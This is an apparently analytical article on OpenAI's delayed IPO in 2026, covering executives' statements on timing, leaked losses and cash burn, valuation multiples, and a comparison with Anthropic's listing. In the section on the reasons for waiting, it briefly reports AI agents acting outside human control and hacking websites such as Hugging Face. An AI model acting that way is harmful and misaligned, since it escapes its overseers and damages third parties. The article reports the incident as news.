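| Date in 2026 | Who | Timing | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Friar | None given | Press interview |
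| June 8 | OpenAI | Undecided; "it may be a while" | Public announcement |
| About June 8 | Altman | "Within the next year" | Leaked message to staff |
| June 25 and 26 | News reports | Possibly 2027 | Not confirmed by OpenAI |
| August 19 | Friar | 2027, or sooner if growth continued | Remark to staff, relayed by two unnamed people |
| September 11 | Altman | "Not 2026" | Recorded interview |
| November 4 | Brockman | Ready in 2027 | Answer on a public stage |
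| December 1 | News report | First half of 2027 | Unnamed people |
| December 3 | Brockman | Would go public; no date in the published quotes | Leaked memo to staff |

### April to June

Altman first spoke publicly about an IPO in the autumn of 2025, calling it the "most likely path" given OpenAI's size and need for capital. In April 2026 Friar declined to give the Associated Press a timeline but said, "I want us to be ready."

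Around the time of the June 8 announcement, Altman told employees in a Slack message that he expected OpenAI to go public "within the next year", but that many things could make the listing earlier or later within that range. The Information published parts of the message on June 10, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI CEO Tells Staff to Expect IPO ‘Within the Next Year’* (2026) relays them.

Taken literally, Altman's range ran to about June 2027, so it still included a listing in the first half of that year. OpenAI's timetable had therefore slipped less by December than headlines about a delay suggested. But according to The Information, a growing number of investors had believed that OpenAI and Anthropic were racing to list as soon as possible, at valuations of around $1 trillion.

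On June 25 the New York Times reported that OpenAI was leaning toward moving its IPO from 2026 to 2027 (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). A day later Bloomberg reported that OpenAI might list as late as 2027, possibly after Anthropic. CNBC added that OpenAI had neither set a date nor held pre-IPO meetings with investors. Shares in SoftBank, which expected to have about $65 billion in OpenAI by October, fell by as much as 13% (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*). SoftBank's shareholders had evidently been counting on an early listing, although OpenAI had never promised one.

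### Friar's staff meeting of August 19

On August 19, six days after Bloomberg reported the $40 billion run rate, Friar told an all-staff meeting that OpenAI "will be a public company in 2027". She said it could list in 2026 if "our business continues to inflect", meaning if growth kept speeding up. CNBC reported the remarks that day, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI CFO Tells Employees Public Debut Coming by 2027* (2026) summarizes them.

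Friar had slides to show that growth was speeding up. According to them, the total run rate had risen 35% since June, enterprise sales had grown 50%, and the coding and work products had 20 million weekly users. If June's run rate was $28.5 billion and $13 billion of it came from business customers, as estimated earlier, enterprise sales had reached about $19.5 billion, just over half of a total near $38.5 billion. That share agrees with what Friar had told shareholders the week before.

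Friar also played down the IPO, calling it "another fundraise", and told staff not to worry if Anthropic listed first. 凤凰网's *OpenAI计划2027年或更早上市* (2026), a Chinese retelling of the CNBC story, includes her guess that Anthropic might publish its filing within weeks and go public in September. Anthropic listed on November 19, and if a finance chief could be two months off about her closest competitor, outsiders' target dates deserve even less trust.

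Friar told employees what year to expect the listing five days after executives had declined to discuss timing with shareholders. She was speaking at a staff meeting, not in public, but many employees own shares, and a remark to thousands of people was likely to leak.

Friar's remarks make some of the mid-August coverage look too hopeful about 2026. Il Giornale had predicted a listing by the end of the year, while 金融界 and Asia Business Daily had pointed to 2027. Friar had left 2026 open, but only as an exception to her plan. The New York Times and Bloomberg had reported the move toward 2027 seven weeks earlier.

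OpenAI may have privately planned to list in 2026. The New York Times described the IPO as pushed back from that year, which implies that someone had planned for it. But OpenAI made no known statement committing it to a 2026 listing. *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says* (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026) attributes the expectation that both companies would go public that year to "the market", which is more accurate than attributing it to OpenAI.

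### Altman rules out 2026

Altman first publicly addressed the timing on Friday, September 11, in an interview with Fortune's editor-in-chief, Alyson Shontell. When she asked whether 2026 was ruled out in favor of 2027, he replied, "I would say not 2026." He also gave the safety explanation for the first time, saying that "given everything happening with safety", it would be an ill-advised moment to go public, and that OpenAI felt no pressure to do so.

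Altman's answer was the first on-the-record confirmation that there would be no IPO in 2026, as Estrada (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*. Dina (2026) had written in August, in *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*, that Friar's remarks put the timing on the record, but those remarks reached the public through unnamed people and did not exclude 2026.

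Stan (2026) argued in *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026* that the delay was old news, since reports had pointed to 2027 for months. That is a fair point about the year, but until September OpenAI had kept open the option of listing sooner. Altman ruled that out without promising a 2027 listing, so Estrada wrote that the IPO might come in 2027 or later.

### "I think so" and the first half of 2027

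Asked at the Wall Street Journal conference on November 4 whether OpenAI would be ready for an IPO the following year, Brockman answered "I think so", according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI总裁称公司大部分收入来自企业销售，预计2027年做好上市准备* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. The headline of 金融界's *OpenAI总裁确认2027年上市* (2026) overstated this as Brockman "confirming" a 2027 listing. Being ready would not commit OpenAI to listing that year, and Kitson reported that the company wanted more money partly in case the 2027 listing slipped.

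The Financial Times reported on December 1, in its story about the unfinished funding round, that OpenAI was aiming to list in the first half of 2027. Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026) credits that newspaper, which had spoken to six people familiar with the fundraising negotiations. It is not clear how many of them also knew the IPO plan. EconoTimes gave the date as the company's own expectation and named no source. It also described the timetable as a shift from 2026, but Altman had already ruled out that year in September, so the new information was that OpenAI was aiming for the first half of 2027.

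Two days later Brockman told staff in a memo, "We're going to become a public company". Bloomberg, which saw the memo, reported that OpenAI was preparing to list in 2027. The passages quoted in *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026) give no date. Brockman did ask staff to plan around six months instead of two years. Six months from early December is about the end of the reported window, but this may be a coincidence, since he gave the speed of change in AI as his reason.

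### The reasons OpenAI gave for waiting

OpenAI's first reason, given in June, was that some of what it wanted to do would probably be easier as a private company. Altman elaborated slightly in a Slack message that discussed recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He wrote that the faster this process looked likely to go, the more sense it might make to delay an IPO, because the technology and the world could change in surprising ways.

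This argument has some logic. A prospectus describes a business and its risks as they stand, so a company that expects both to change greatly within months would have to keep correcting the document, and shareholders might sue if it didn't. But private investors face the same uncertainty, and OpenAI sold them about $11 billion of shares in November. The argument is a stronger reason to avoid public disclosure and daily share prices than to avoid selling shares.

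Altman's September explanation followed a week of alarm about AI safety. Ma describes groups of AI agents that had acted outside human control and hacked websites, including Hugging Face, where developers share AI models. On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, announced his resignation from Anthropic and accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. The same week, Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was considering slowing its most advanced work.

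Altman argued that OpenAI should stay private so that it would be free to make decisions that were "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders". He said its split between a nonprofit and a for-profit company was designed for such decisions. However, that structure would survive a listing. OpenAI's directors must already put the mission ahead of shareholders' financial interests on safety questions, and they could still do so then, but it could be more painful. If OpenAI held back a profitable model, its share price might fall the same day, reducing employees' savings.

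Anthropic's listing is evidence that safety worries do not rule out going public. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development on September 12, the day Fortune published Altman's remarks, and the company listed ten weeks later. Amodei may have judged the risks of a listing differently from Altman, or Anthropic may have needed the money more, but in either case OpenAI had a choice about whether to list.

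Stan was also suspicious because the explanation had changed while the date stayed the same. Stan counted at least three explanations for OpenAI's delay, first valuation, then readiness and finally safety, but allowed that the last might still be true. The Slack message supports Altman on this point, because in it he linked the timing to the dangers of fast AI progress, or at least to its surprises, about two weeks before the press reported that he was holding out for a higher price.

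The sequence of events also suggests that safety influenced part of the decision. The September alarm about safety cannot explain why OpenAI was already leaning toward 2027 in June. But on August 19 Friar still thought a 2026 listing was possible if growth continued, and it did, with the run rate rising at least 70% over the third quarter. Altman ruled out 2026 three weeks after her remark. Public concern about safety had risen sharply in between, while nothing reported about OpenAI's sales had got worse. Safety may therefore have led OpenAI to rule out 2026, even if other considerations had already made a listing that year unlikely.

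By December, OpenAI was still private but already faced some of the pressure Altman had hoped to avoid. Brockman told staff in his memo that listing would bring more scrutiny of business metrics. He made "time-discounted revenue", which values money earned soon above money earned later, the company's guiding measure. OpenAI would still make some long-term bets, such as drug development.

Friar's own reason, which she gave staff in August, was that the $122 billion raised in March gave OpenAI flexibility over when to list. The payment schedule shows that only about $67 billion of it had arrived by then and $35 billion was conditional, so OpenAI had some flexibility, but less than the headline figure implied. Within weeks it was asking private investors for another $30 billion.

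### The reasons that others gave

According to Dina's June article, Altman had reportedly rejected an earlier listing at a lower price and was holding out for a $1 trillion valuation. OpenAI has not said this publicly.

Waiting for a $1 trillion valuation would have only slightly reduced the dilution of existing shareholders. If OpenAI raised $50 billion by selling new shares, the buyers would get 5.5% of the company at a pre-money valuation of $852 billion, compared with 4.8% at $1 trillion. The difference matters more to the investors who bought at $852 billion in March, since a listing at that price would give them no profit.

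Price is also a poor explanation for what happened after June. In September OpenAI was about to ask private investors for a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, so it must have thought $1 trillion was within reach, but Altman still ruled out listing in 2026. His target may have risen, or he may have doubted that public investors would pay as much as private ones. A private round needs only a few willing buyers, while public shares can fall below the IPO price on the first morning of trading.

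Competition for investors' money is a better-supported explanation. Ma writes that SpaceX's IPO was a top consideration for OpenAI in June. SpaceX raised $85 billion, more than the roughly $75 billion it had planned, and its valuation climbed to $1.8 trillion before the shares quickly fell sharply. That could have worried OpenAI because large funds had less cash left for another enormous IPO, and those that had bought SpaceX near its peak had reason to be careful about the next one.

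Anthropic's listing raised the same problem, because it drew on many of the same investors. Going second had one advantage, since OpenAI could see how public investors valued a company much like itself. Friar had told staff, "We are running our own race," but OpenAI then hurried to close its private round before Anthropic listed, so it clearly took Anthropic's timing into account.

Waiting until spring gives funds time to recover, but another large supply of shares could arrive then. If Anthropic's lock-up lasts the typical six months or so from November 19, its employees and early investors could start selling in mid-May 2027, late in OpenAI's reported window.

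Falling AI shares explain less about the original decision. Ma notes that markets were already choppy in June, and they still were in September, after renewed escalation of the war with Iran had pushed up oil prices and inflation forecasts. But the steepest falls in AI shares came in October and November, after Altman had ruled out 2026. Those falls could still push the listing to later in 2027. In November 金融界 suggested that the decline in AI shares had made the outlook for both companies' IPOs less certain, and added that the price of AI tokens had dropped 35% since late June, to about $0.59 per million. If prices keep falling that fast, OpenAI will have to sell much more AI just to keep revenue level, which will make it harder to achieve the growth it would want to show in a prospectus.

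Altman said in September only that OpenAI would list when the business was ready, which could refer to audits, management or sales growth. Dina's August article relays CNBC's report that investors wanted a clearer view of OpenAI's finances before a listing. A spring IPO would let the company show them a full year of audited accounts, which is a good reason to choose spring over January. No one at OpenAI has publicly given this reason, which is inferred from the filing rules.

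### The case for listing sooner

OpenAI needs a great deal of money, and Friar told the Associated Press in April that public markets were "much bigger than the private markets". Nate Elliott, an analyst at the research firm Emarketer, said in June that OpenAI had few other sources of the capital it needed to cover its costs. Elliott thought OpenAI was losing its early lead to Google and Anthropic, which made the moment "precarious" but also made the need for money more urgent.

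The later figures strengthen that argument. Radar Digital cites a report by The Information that OpenAI could burn another $40 billion in 2027, after $45 billion in 2026. Going public could also release the conditional $35 billion from Amazon, so waiting could delay that money as well as the IPO proceeds.

Friar also argued in April that an IPO is a "credentializing moment" because outsiders check the company's balance sheet and the SEC oversees the company. This could help OpenAI sell to the large companies that now supply most of its revenue, since a bank choosing an AI supplier wants to know that the supplier will still exist in five years. The added scrutiny would benefit lenders too. Audited public accounts might have prevented much of the confusion in October over whether OpenAI's run rate was $50 billion or $70 billion.

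In hindsight, early autumn looks like a good time to have listed. OpenAI's run rate was growing quickly, the sharpest falls in AI shares had not begun, and Anthropic had not yet raised its money. In November, Anthropic showed that investors would still put money into a large AI company.

But OpenAI would have had to publish its losses in the prospectus, and its sales stopped growing soon afterwards. Investors who bought shares in October because of the third-quarter results would have learned within months that sales were about 20% below the internal forecast, and some would probably have sued. OpenAI avoided that by waiting, but it will have to explain the months without growth to investors before they buy.

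## What the revenue figure does for OpenAI's case to investors

The case for OpenAI's shares starts with fast growth from a large base. Third-quarter revenue was about $10 billion, nearly three times as much as a year earlier, according to a Bloomberg report cited in EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Adjusted Operating Loss Rises to About $10.9 Billion* (2026). OpenAI told investors it expects revenue of $35 billion for 2026 and $105 billion for 2027, according to a Financial Times report cited in Dina's *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (2026).

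Kitson reports that OpenAI claims 1.2 billion weekly users and nearly 100 million paying subscribers, so about one user in twelve pays. Supporters see the rest as future subscribers or an audience for ads. OpenAI also said its number of business customers had doubled.

Friar's argument that public markets hold far more money than private ones looked stronger after November. Anthropic raised more than $100 billion when it listed, over nine times what OpenAI had raised from private investors that month.

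The $40 billion run rate helped OpenAI's case to investors because it was more recent than the quarterly accounts. Five days after Bloomberg published the figure, the Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic's second-quarter sales had overtaken OpenAI's, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic Beats OpenAI in Revenue for First Time* (2026) recounts. OpenAI's $6.7 billion for that quarter comes to $26.8 billion a year. An investor who believed the $40 billion figure could conclude that OpenAI's sales had picked up since the weak second quarter.

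But a run rate doesn't include costs. Before Anthropic published its prospectus, an analyst in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* said investors still lacked audited earnings, gross margin, cash flow and the share of sales from the largest customers. Leaks have supplied some of the first three for OpenAI.

### OpenAI's losses

The most reliable figures are for 2025, because they come from audited accounts. Zitron (2026) saw the documents and published the figures on June 15 in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, writing that the Financial Times had independently verified them. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, which left an operating loss of $20.92 billion before interest, tax and gains or losses on financing.

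OpenAI's net loss for 2025 was $38.5 billion, much larger than its operating loss, mainly because of changes in the value of investors' rights to convert their stakes into shares. Those changes used no cash, so the operating loss is a better measure of how the business performed.

A company's run rate can be much higher than its revenue for the year. OpenAI ended 2025 with a reported run rate of $21.4 billion, about 64% more than the revenue in its 2025 accounts.

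The figures for 2026 are unaudited. The Information reported the first-quarter figures on June 16 from documents that OpenAI had given shareholders, according to *烧钱与营收同步三倍增长，OpenAI Q1财务数据凸显AI盈利困局* (龙, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported the second-quarter figures on August 18, and CBINEWS's *OpenAI二季度营收增长18%，但亏损加剧* (2026) summarizes its report. The third-quarter revenue figure comes from Bloomberg's report of a November 10 call with investors, and the loss figure comes from a December 1 report in the Financial Times.

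| Period | Revenue | Gross margin | Operating loss | Loss per $1 of revenue | First reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $3.7 billion | 28% | $8.8 billion | $2.37 | Zitron |
| 2025 | $13.1 billion | 43% | $20.9 billion | $1.60 | Zitron |
| First quarter of 2026 | $5.7 billion | 39% | $9.3 billion | $1.63 | The Information |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $6.7 billion | Not reported | $12.3 billion | $1.84 | Wall Street Journal |
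| Third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | Not reported | $13.5 billion | $1.35 | Bloomberg, Financial Times |

The losses per dollar and the gross margins for 2024 and 2025 are calculated from the reported figures. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service, which for OpenAI is mostly the computing needed to answer users' requests.

OpenAI lost about $35 billion on revenue of $22.4 billion in the first nine months of 2026, far more than it lost in all of 2025. However, its loss fell relative to revenue in the third quarter.

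OpenAI's gross margin may have slipped since late 2025. The Information reported a rise to 39% from 33% a year earlier, but the audited accounts give 43% for 2025 as a whole. This comparison assumes that both sources count costs the same way. OpenAI may also have moved costs between categories, which it would have to explain in a public S-1.

### Why losses can grow when sales double

An AI company pays for computing to serve its users, and this cost rises with use. It also pays for computing to train its next model before that model has earned anything. The table shows a hypothetical company whose sales double every year.

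| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100 | $200 | $400 |
| Cost of serving users | $60 | $110 | $200 |
| Left after serving users | $40 | $90 | $200 |
| Cost of training | $90 | $190 | $190 |
| Operating result | Loss of $50 | Loss of $100 | Profit of $10 |

In the second year, serving each user gets cheaper and sales double, but the loss also doubles because the training bill grows by more than the company earns from its users. In the third year, the training bill stops growing and the company makes a profit. OpenAI's supporters expect it to reach something like the third year. Its critics doubt that the training bill will ever stop growing, since a company that trains less may lose its customers to a rival with a better model.

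OpenAI's accounts for 2024 and 2025 look like the first two columns, with sales and marketing as an additional large expense. The money left after serving users rose by about $4.5 billion, but spending on research and development, which includes training, rose by $11.4 billion. Sales and marketing spending rose by $4.6 billion, enough by itself to use up the gain.

Free users complicate OpenAI's case to investors. CBINEWS notes that the company still subsidizes hundreds of millions of people who use ChatGPT without paying, so its billion-user audience is an expense as well as an opportunity.

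OpenAI's growth appears to have become less expensive in recent quarters, though its costs still rose by more than its revenue. Between the first and second quarters of 2026, revenue rose by $1 billion and costs by $4 billion, or $4 for each extra dollar of revenue. Between the second and third, revenue rose by $3.3 billion and costs by $4.5 billion, or about $1.36 for each extra dollar.

### Cash use and computing commitments

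OpenAI's cash use has at times been much smaller than its losses. In the first quarter of 2026, it had an operating loss of $9.3 billion but used $3.7 billion of cash. More than $2.3 billion of the difference was pay in shares. Some of the rest may be unpaid bills or customers' advance payments.

That gap did not last. On December 1 The Information reported that OpenAI expected to burn $45 billion in 2026, about 80% more than it had forecast. OpenAI burned $3.7 billion in the first quarter, so to reach $45 billion it would have to average about $4.6 billion a month for the rest of the year.

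The table lists OpenAI's reported forecasts of how much cash it will use. The Paypers gave the 2028 figure in June without naming its source, and the others come from The Information and the Financial Times.

| Forecast | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2026 to 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported in June | $25 billion | $57 billion | $85 billion | |
| Made in May | | | | About $305 billion |
| July presentation | | | | $278 billion |
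| Reported on December 1 | $45 billion | $40 billion | | |

The forecasts for 2026 and 2027 add up to $82 billion in the June version and $85 billion in the December version, so OpenAI expects to spend about the same amount over the two years, but much sooner. Its expectation that 2027 will cost less than 2026 is untested, and investors have just seen the company miss its cash forecast for the current year by $20 billion.

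Almost all of the extra cash use must have come from higher spending or earlier payments, because expected revenue did not fall. The July presentation put 2026 revenue at about $36 billion, compared with $35 billion in the December forecast.

The July presentation, which OpenAI had prepared for a computing deal, became public through the Financial Times on September 18. It projected about $856 billion in spending on computing and infrastructure from 2026 to 2030. In February, OpenAI had given investors a target of about $600 billion, though Stan (2026) cautions in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* that the older figure may have covered less. According to 凤凰网's *AI太烧钱* (2026), the same presentation forecast total revenue of $840 billion for those five years, which is less than the planned spending on computing and infrastructure.

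Some of that spending is already under contract. OpenAI reportedly told shareholders that at the end of 2025 it had agreed to buy an estimated $665 billion of computing from cloud companies by 2030. Most of that sum was not on its balance sheet, because accounting rules generally don't treat a service as a debt until the supplier has delivered it. Investors have also complained that some of OpenAI's commitments are not binding. If so, OpenAI has more room to cut back in a bad year, but the headline figures are a weaker guide to what it will build.

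OpenAI would need more money around the middle of 2028, by a rough estimate. It had about $40 billion in cash and securities at the end of 2025. By November 2026 it should have received about $87 billion from the March investors and $11 billion from the autumn round. Cash burn of $45 billion and the $7 billion share buyback would leave about $86 billion at the end of 2026, and $46 billion would remain a year later. If OpenAI still burns $85 billion in 2028, that $46 billion would last a little over six months. With Amazon's conditional $35 billion, the money would last almost to the end of that year.

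The July presentation matches this estimate, since it showed the March money running out in 2028. In August, Dina took Friar's remarks about flexibility to mean that OpenAI did not need the cash from an IPO. That interpretation was reasonable for 2027, but OpenAI also has to convince suppliers that it can pay bills due in 2029 and 2030.

### How much investors pay for a dollar of sales

A revenue multiple is a company's valuation divided by its yearly revenue or its run rate. A multiple of 20 means investors pay $20 for each dollar of annual sales. At a given valuation, a higher revenue figure produces a lower multiple.

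| Valuation | Revenue figure | Multiple |
|---|---|---|
| $852 billion, set in March | $25 billion, run rate at the end of February | 34 |
| $852 billion | $40 billion, run rate reported in August | 21 |
| $1.4 trillion, sought in September | $70 billion, disputed run rate for September | 20 |
| $1.4 trillion | $50 billion, OpenAI's run rate for September | 28 |
| $1.25 trillion, price in November | $50 billion, run rate at the end of November | 25 |
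| $1.25 trillion | $35 billion, expected revenue for 2026 | 36 |
| $1.25 trillion | $105 billion, forecast revenue for 2027 | 12 |

At OpenAI's March valuation, investors paid $34 for each dollar of sales. The $40 billion run rate reported in August lowered that to $21 at the same valuation. Morningstar reported Anthropic's May valuation as $965 billion, also about 21 times its run rate of $47 billion. OpenAI could therefore argue that it was no more expensive than its rival and deserved a higher valuation.

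That argument weakens if the $40 billion included Azure income that had since ended. On the roughly $35 billion that fits OpenAI's later accounts, the multiple was 24. In *二季度收入仅增18%！OpenAI“暴雷”，远低于Anthropic*, 赵 cites an Axios report that Brockman had shared the $40 billion figure inside the company. That would be better evidence than Bloomberg's unnamed sources that the number was OpenAI's own, but it would not show which sales were included.

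The run rate made a bigger difference to the valuation in the autumn. For an investor who believed it was $70 billion, $1.4 trillion was 20 times sales, slightly below the August multiple. For one who believed it was $50 billion, the multiple was 28, about a third higher than in August. At 20 times sales, a $50 billion run rate implied a valuation of only $1 trillion. The $20 billion disagreement about sales therefore meant a $400 billion difference in valuation, which helps to explain why investors in the funding round cared so much about how OpenAI counted its revenue.

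A company with a low multiple can still be overpriced, because the multiple leaves out costs. A company that loses $1.35 on each dollar of sales should normally sell for less than one that breaks even. The multiple of 12 in the last row also depends on OpenAI tripling its revenue in a year.

### Anthropic's listing as a benchmark

Anthropic gave investors a set of public accounts to compare with OpenAI's leaked ones. It announced its confidential IPO submission on June 1, a week before OpenAI announced its own, without setting the number of shares or the price. In June, analysts at PitchBook, an investment data firm, expected Anthropic's disclosures to limit what OpenAI could charge for its shares. They said gross margin would matter most (PitchBook, 2026).

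Anthropic sold more shares in its IPO than it had planned, and at a higher price. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 17, offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. A day later the company sold 980 million at $83, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion. Investors had ordered close to seven times as many shares as were on offer, according to Dina (2026), in *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn*.

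Reports of how much Anthropic's IPO raised differ mainly because they count different shares. At $83 each, the 980 million shares in the offering come to $81.3 billion. The co-founders were selling about 24 million of those, so Anthropic received roughly $79.4 billion, the figure reported in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026). Google, Nvidia and five other partners agreed to buy another $26 billion of non-voting shares at the same price. That brings Anthropic's proceeds to about $105 billion, or up to $118 billion if the banks used their option to sell more shares.

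Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on November 19, their first day of trading, and rose as high as $114.99, which briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion. By the afternoon they had fallen to about $95, still 14% above the offer price, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

Some professional investors had stayed away from Anthropic's IPO. Will Hobbs, chief investment officer at the British wealth manager Brooks Macdonald, found the valuation "too rich for our tastes" (Krudy, 2026, *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*). He cited uncertainty about the size of the market and how well AI companies can keep out competitors. Both doubts also apply to OpenAI.

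OpenAI and Anthropic differ most clearly in their losses. The Anthropic figures below come from its prospectus, as reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Oreskovic, Nolan and Rijo, 2026).

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | About $10 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Operating loss, third quarter | About $13.5 billion | $0.57 billion |
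| Adjusted operating result, third quarter | Loss of about $10.9 billion | Profit of about $2.5 billion |
| Revenue, first nine months | About $22.4 billion | $33.2 billion |
| Operating loss, first nine months | About $35.1 billion | $1.3 billion |

OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter was about 24 times Anthropic's, and the Financial Times noted that it exceeded all the operating losses in Anthropic's history. Anthropic's loss included $2 billion of charges for matching employees' donations to charity, which its adjusted result excludes along with share-based pay. EconoTimes calculated OpenAI's adjusted loss from margins reported in the Wall Street Journal but does not list what OpenAI excluded, so the two adjusted figures may not be exactly comparable.

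The dispute over how to count cloud sales has no bearing on this gap, because the choice of method changes revenue but not profit.

Anthropic's net loss was $104 billion in the first nine months, far more than its revenue, but most of it came from the rising value of notes that investors could convert into shares. Operating cash flow for the period was $6.6 billion, according to Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies.

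Anthropic also disclosed in its prospectus that more than 1,900 customers had each brought in over $1 million in the previous year, including about 250 that brought in over $10 million, Rijo reports. OpenAI has said that it has more than two million business customers, but not how many are large. Its total counts a company that pays for five ChatGPT accounts the same as a bank that spends $10 million.

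Anthropic's IPO valuation gives a rough guide to OpenAI's value. Annualized third-quarter revenue was $68 billion for Anthropic and $40 billion for OpenAI. The IPO valued Anthropic at about 22 times that revenue, and the same multiple would value OpenAI at about $880 billion, close to its March valuation. If Anthropic's cloud sales were counted net, the estimate for OpenAI would rise to about $960 billion. Both figures are well below $1.25 trillion, even before any discount for OpenAI's losses.

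The result depends heavily on Anthropic's share price, and later reports of that price conflict. The Financial Times put Anthropic's value at $1.4 trillion at the start of December, slightly below its IPO valuation. But coverage of the December 4 market falls put the shares 45% above their offer price, which implies a value of about $2.2 trillion. A rise that large within three days is unlikely, so one of the figures is probably wrong or leaves out some shares. Applying Anthropic's multiple to OpenAI gives a value of a little over $800 billion if Anthropic is worth $1.4 trillion, or about $1.3 trillion if it is worth $2.2 trillion. OpenAI's autumn price would look fair at the higher figure.

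OpenAI's $1.25 trillion valuation was 17% below Anthropic's IPO valuation. An investor in both companies told the Financial Times, "They do not deserve to be within 20 per cent of one another."

Anthropic's listing helps OpenAI in one respect, because it showed that investors will accept little say over how an AI company is run. Anthropic's founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and an independent trust can choose a majority of the directors. Investors still bought more shares than Anthropic first offered, so the OpenAI Foundation's control may not deter many of them.

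### The defense of OpenAI's spending

Anthropic's accounts give a good reason for buying computing power early. The company attributed its third-quarter loss mainly to the donation charges and $5 billion of computing under short-term contracts, which "currently costs significantly more" than capacity it had ordered years ahead. OpenAI's large commitments could save it from paying such prices if demand keeps growing.

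Anthropic has since made the same kind of bet. By the time of its amended filing, it had signed about $895 billion of commitments over roughly two decades, almost all for computing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) adds that this total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion of estimated payments. Investors who bought Anthropic's shares evidently did not see commitments of this size as disqualifying. However, OpenAI's reported bills fall due by 2030, and it has less revenue to pay them with. 龙 warns that these bills become a heavy fixed cost if demand disappoints.

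Supporters can also point out that OpenAI's adjusted operating loss fell from about $1.50 per dollar of revenue in the second quarter to $1.09 in the third. Anthropic went from an operating loss of about $1.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to a profit of $974 million in the second, which shows that a leading AI developer can become profitable quickly when sales surge. But Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in that quarter, while OpenAI's sales were flat in October and November. OpenAI's margin will probably worsen again if its costs kept rising during those months.

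The lower five-year forecast for cash burn is weaker evidence. OpenAI cut the amount it expects to burn through 2030 from $305 billion to $278 billion while planning to use more computing. Stan explains that partners will pay for much of the construction, so the cost does not appear in OpenAI's cash flow at first. Those partners still expect to earn their money back, presumably from OpenAI's later payments.

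The most important forecast for a 2027 IPO is that OpenAI's revenue will reach $105 billion that year. To get there from a run rate of $50 billion at the start of the year, OpenAI would have to increase its monthly sales by about 11% every month, and would end 2027 with a run rate of around $175 billion. Its run rate grew by an average of about 8% a month from the end of 2025 to November 2026. At that pace, 2027 revenue would be about $85 billion, which would still be very fast growth but $20 billion short of the forecast. If sales stayed flat, revenue would be $50 billion.

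Beyond 2027, the case depends on how much of its revenue OpenAI can eventually keep. PitchBook estimated that Anthropic would need gross margins of 40% to 50% and revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030 to justify a valuation of $965 billion. OpenAI's revenue target for that year, $350 billion, is near the bottom of that range, and its last reported gross margin was just below 40%. But its autumn valuation was almost a third higher than $965 billion.

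If OpenAI reaches $350 billion in revenue in 2030 and investors value it at 25 times its yearly profit, the return for someone who bought at a $1.25 trillion valuation at the end of 2026 would depend on its profit margin. At a 20% margin, OpenAI would be worth $1.75 trillion and the investor would have earned about 9% a year. At 30%, the return would be about 20% a year. At 10%, the company would be worth $875 billion and the investor would have lost 30% of the money. Selling new shares to cover losses would lower all three results.
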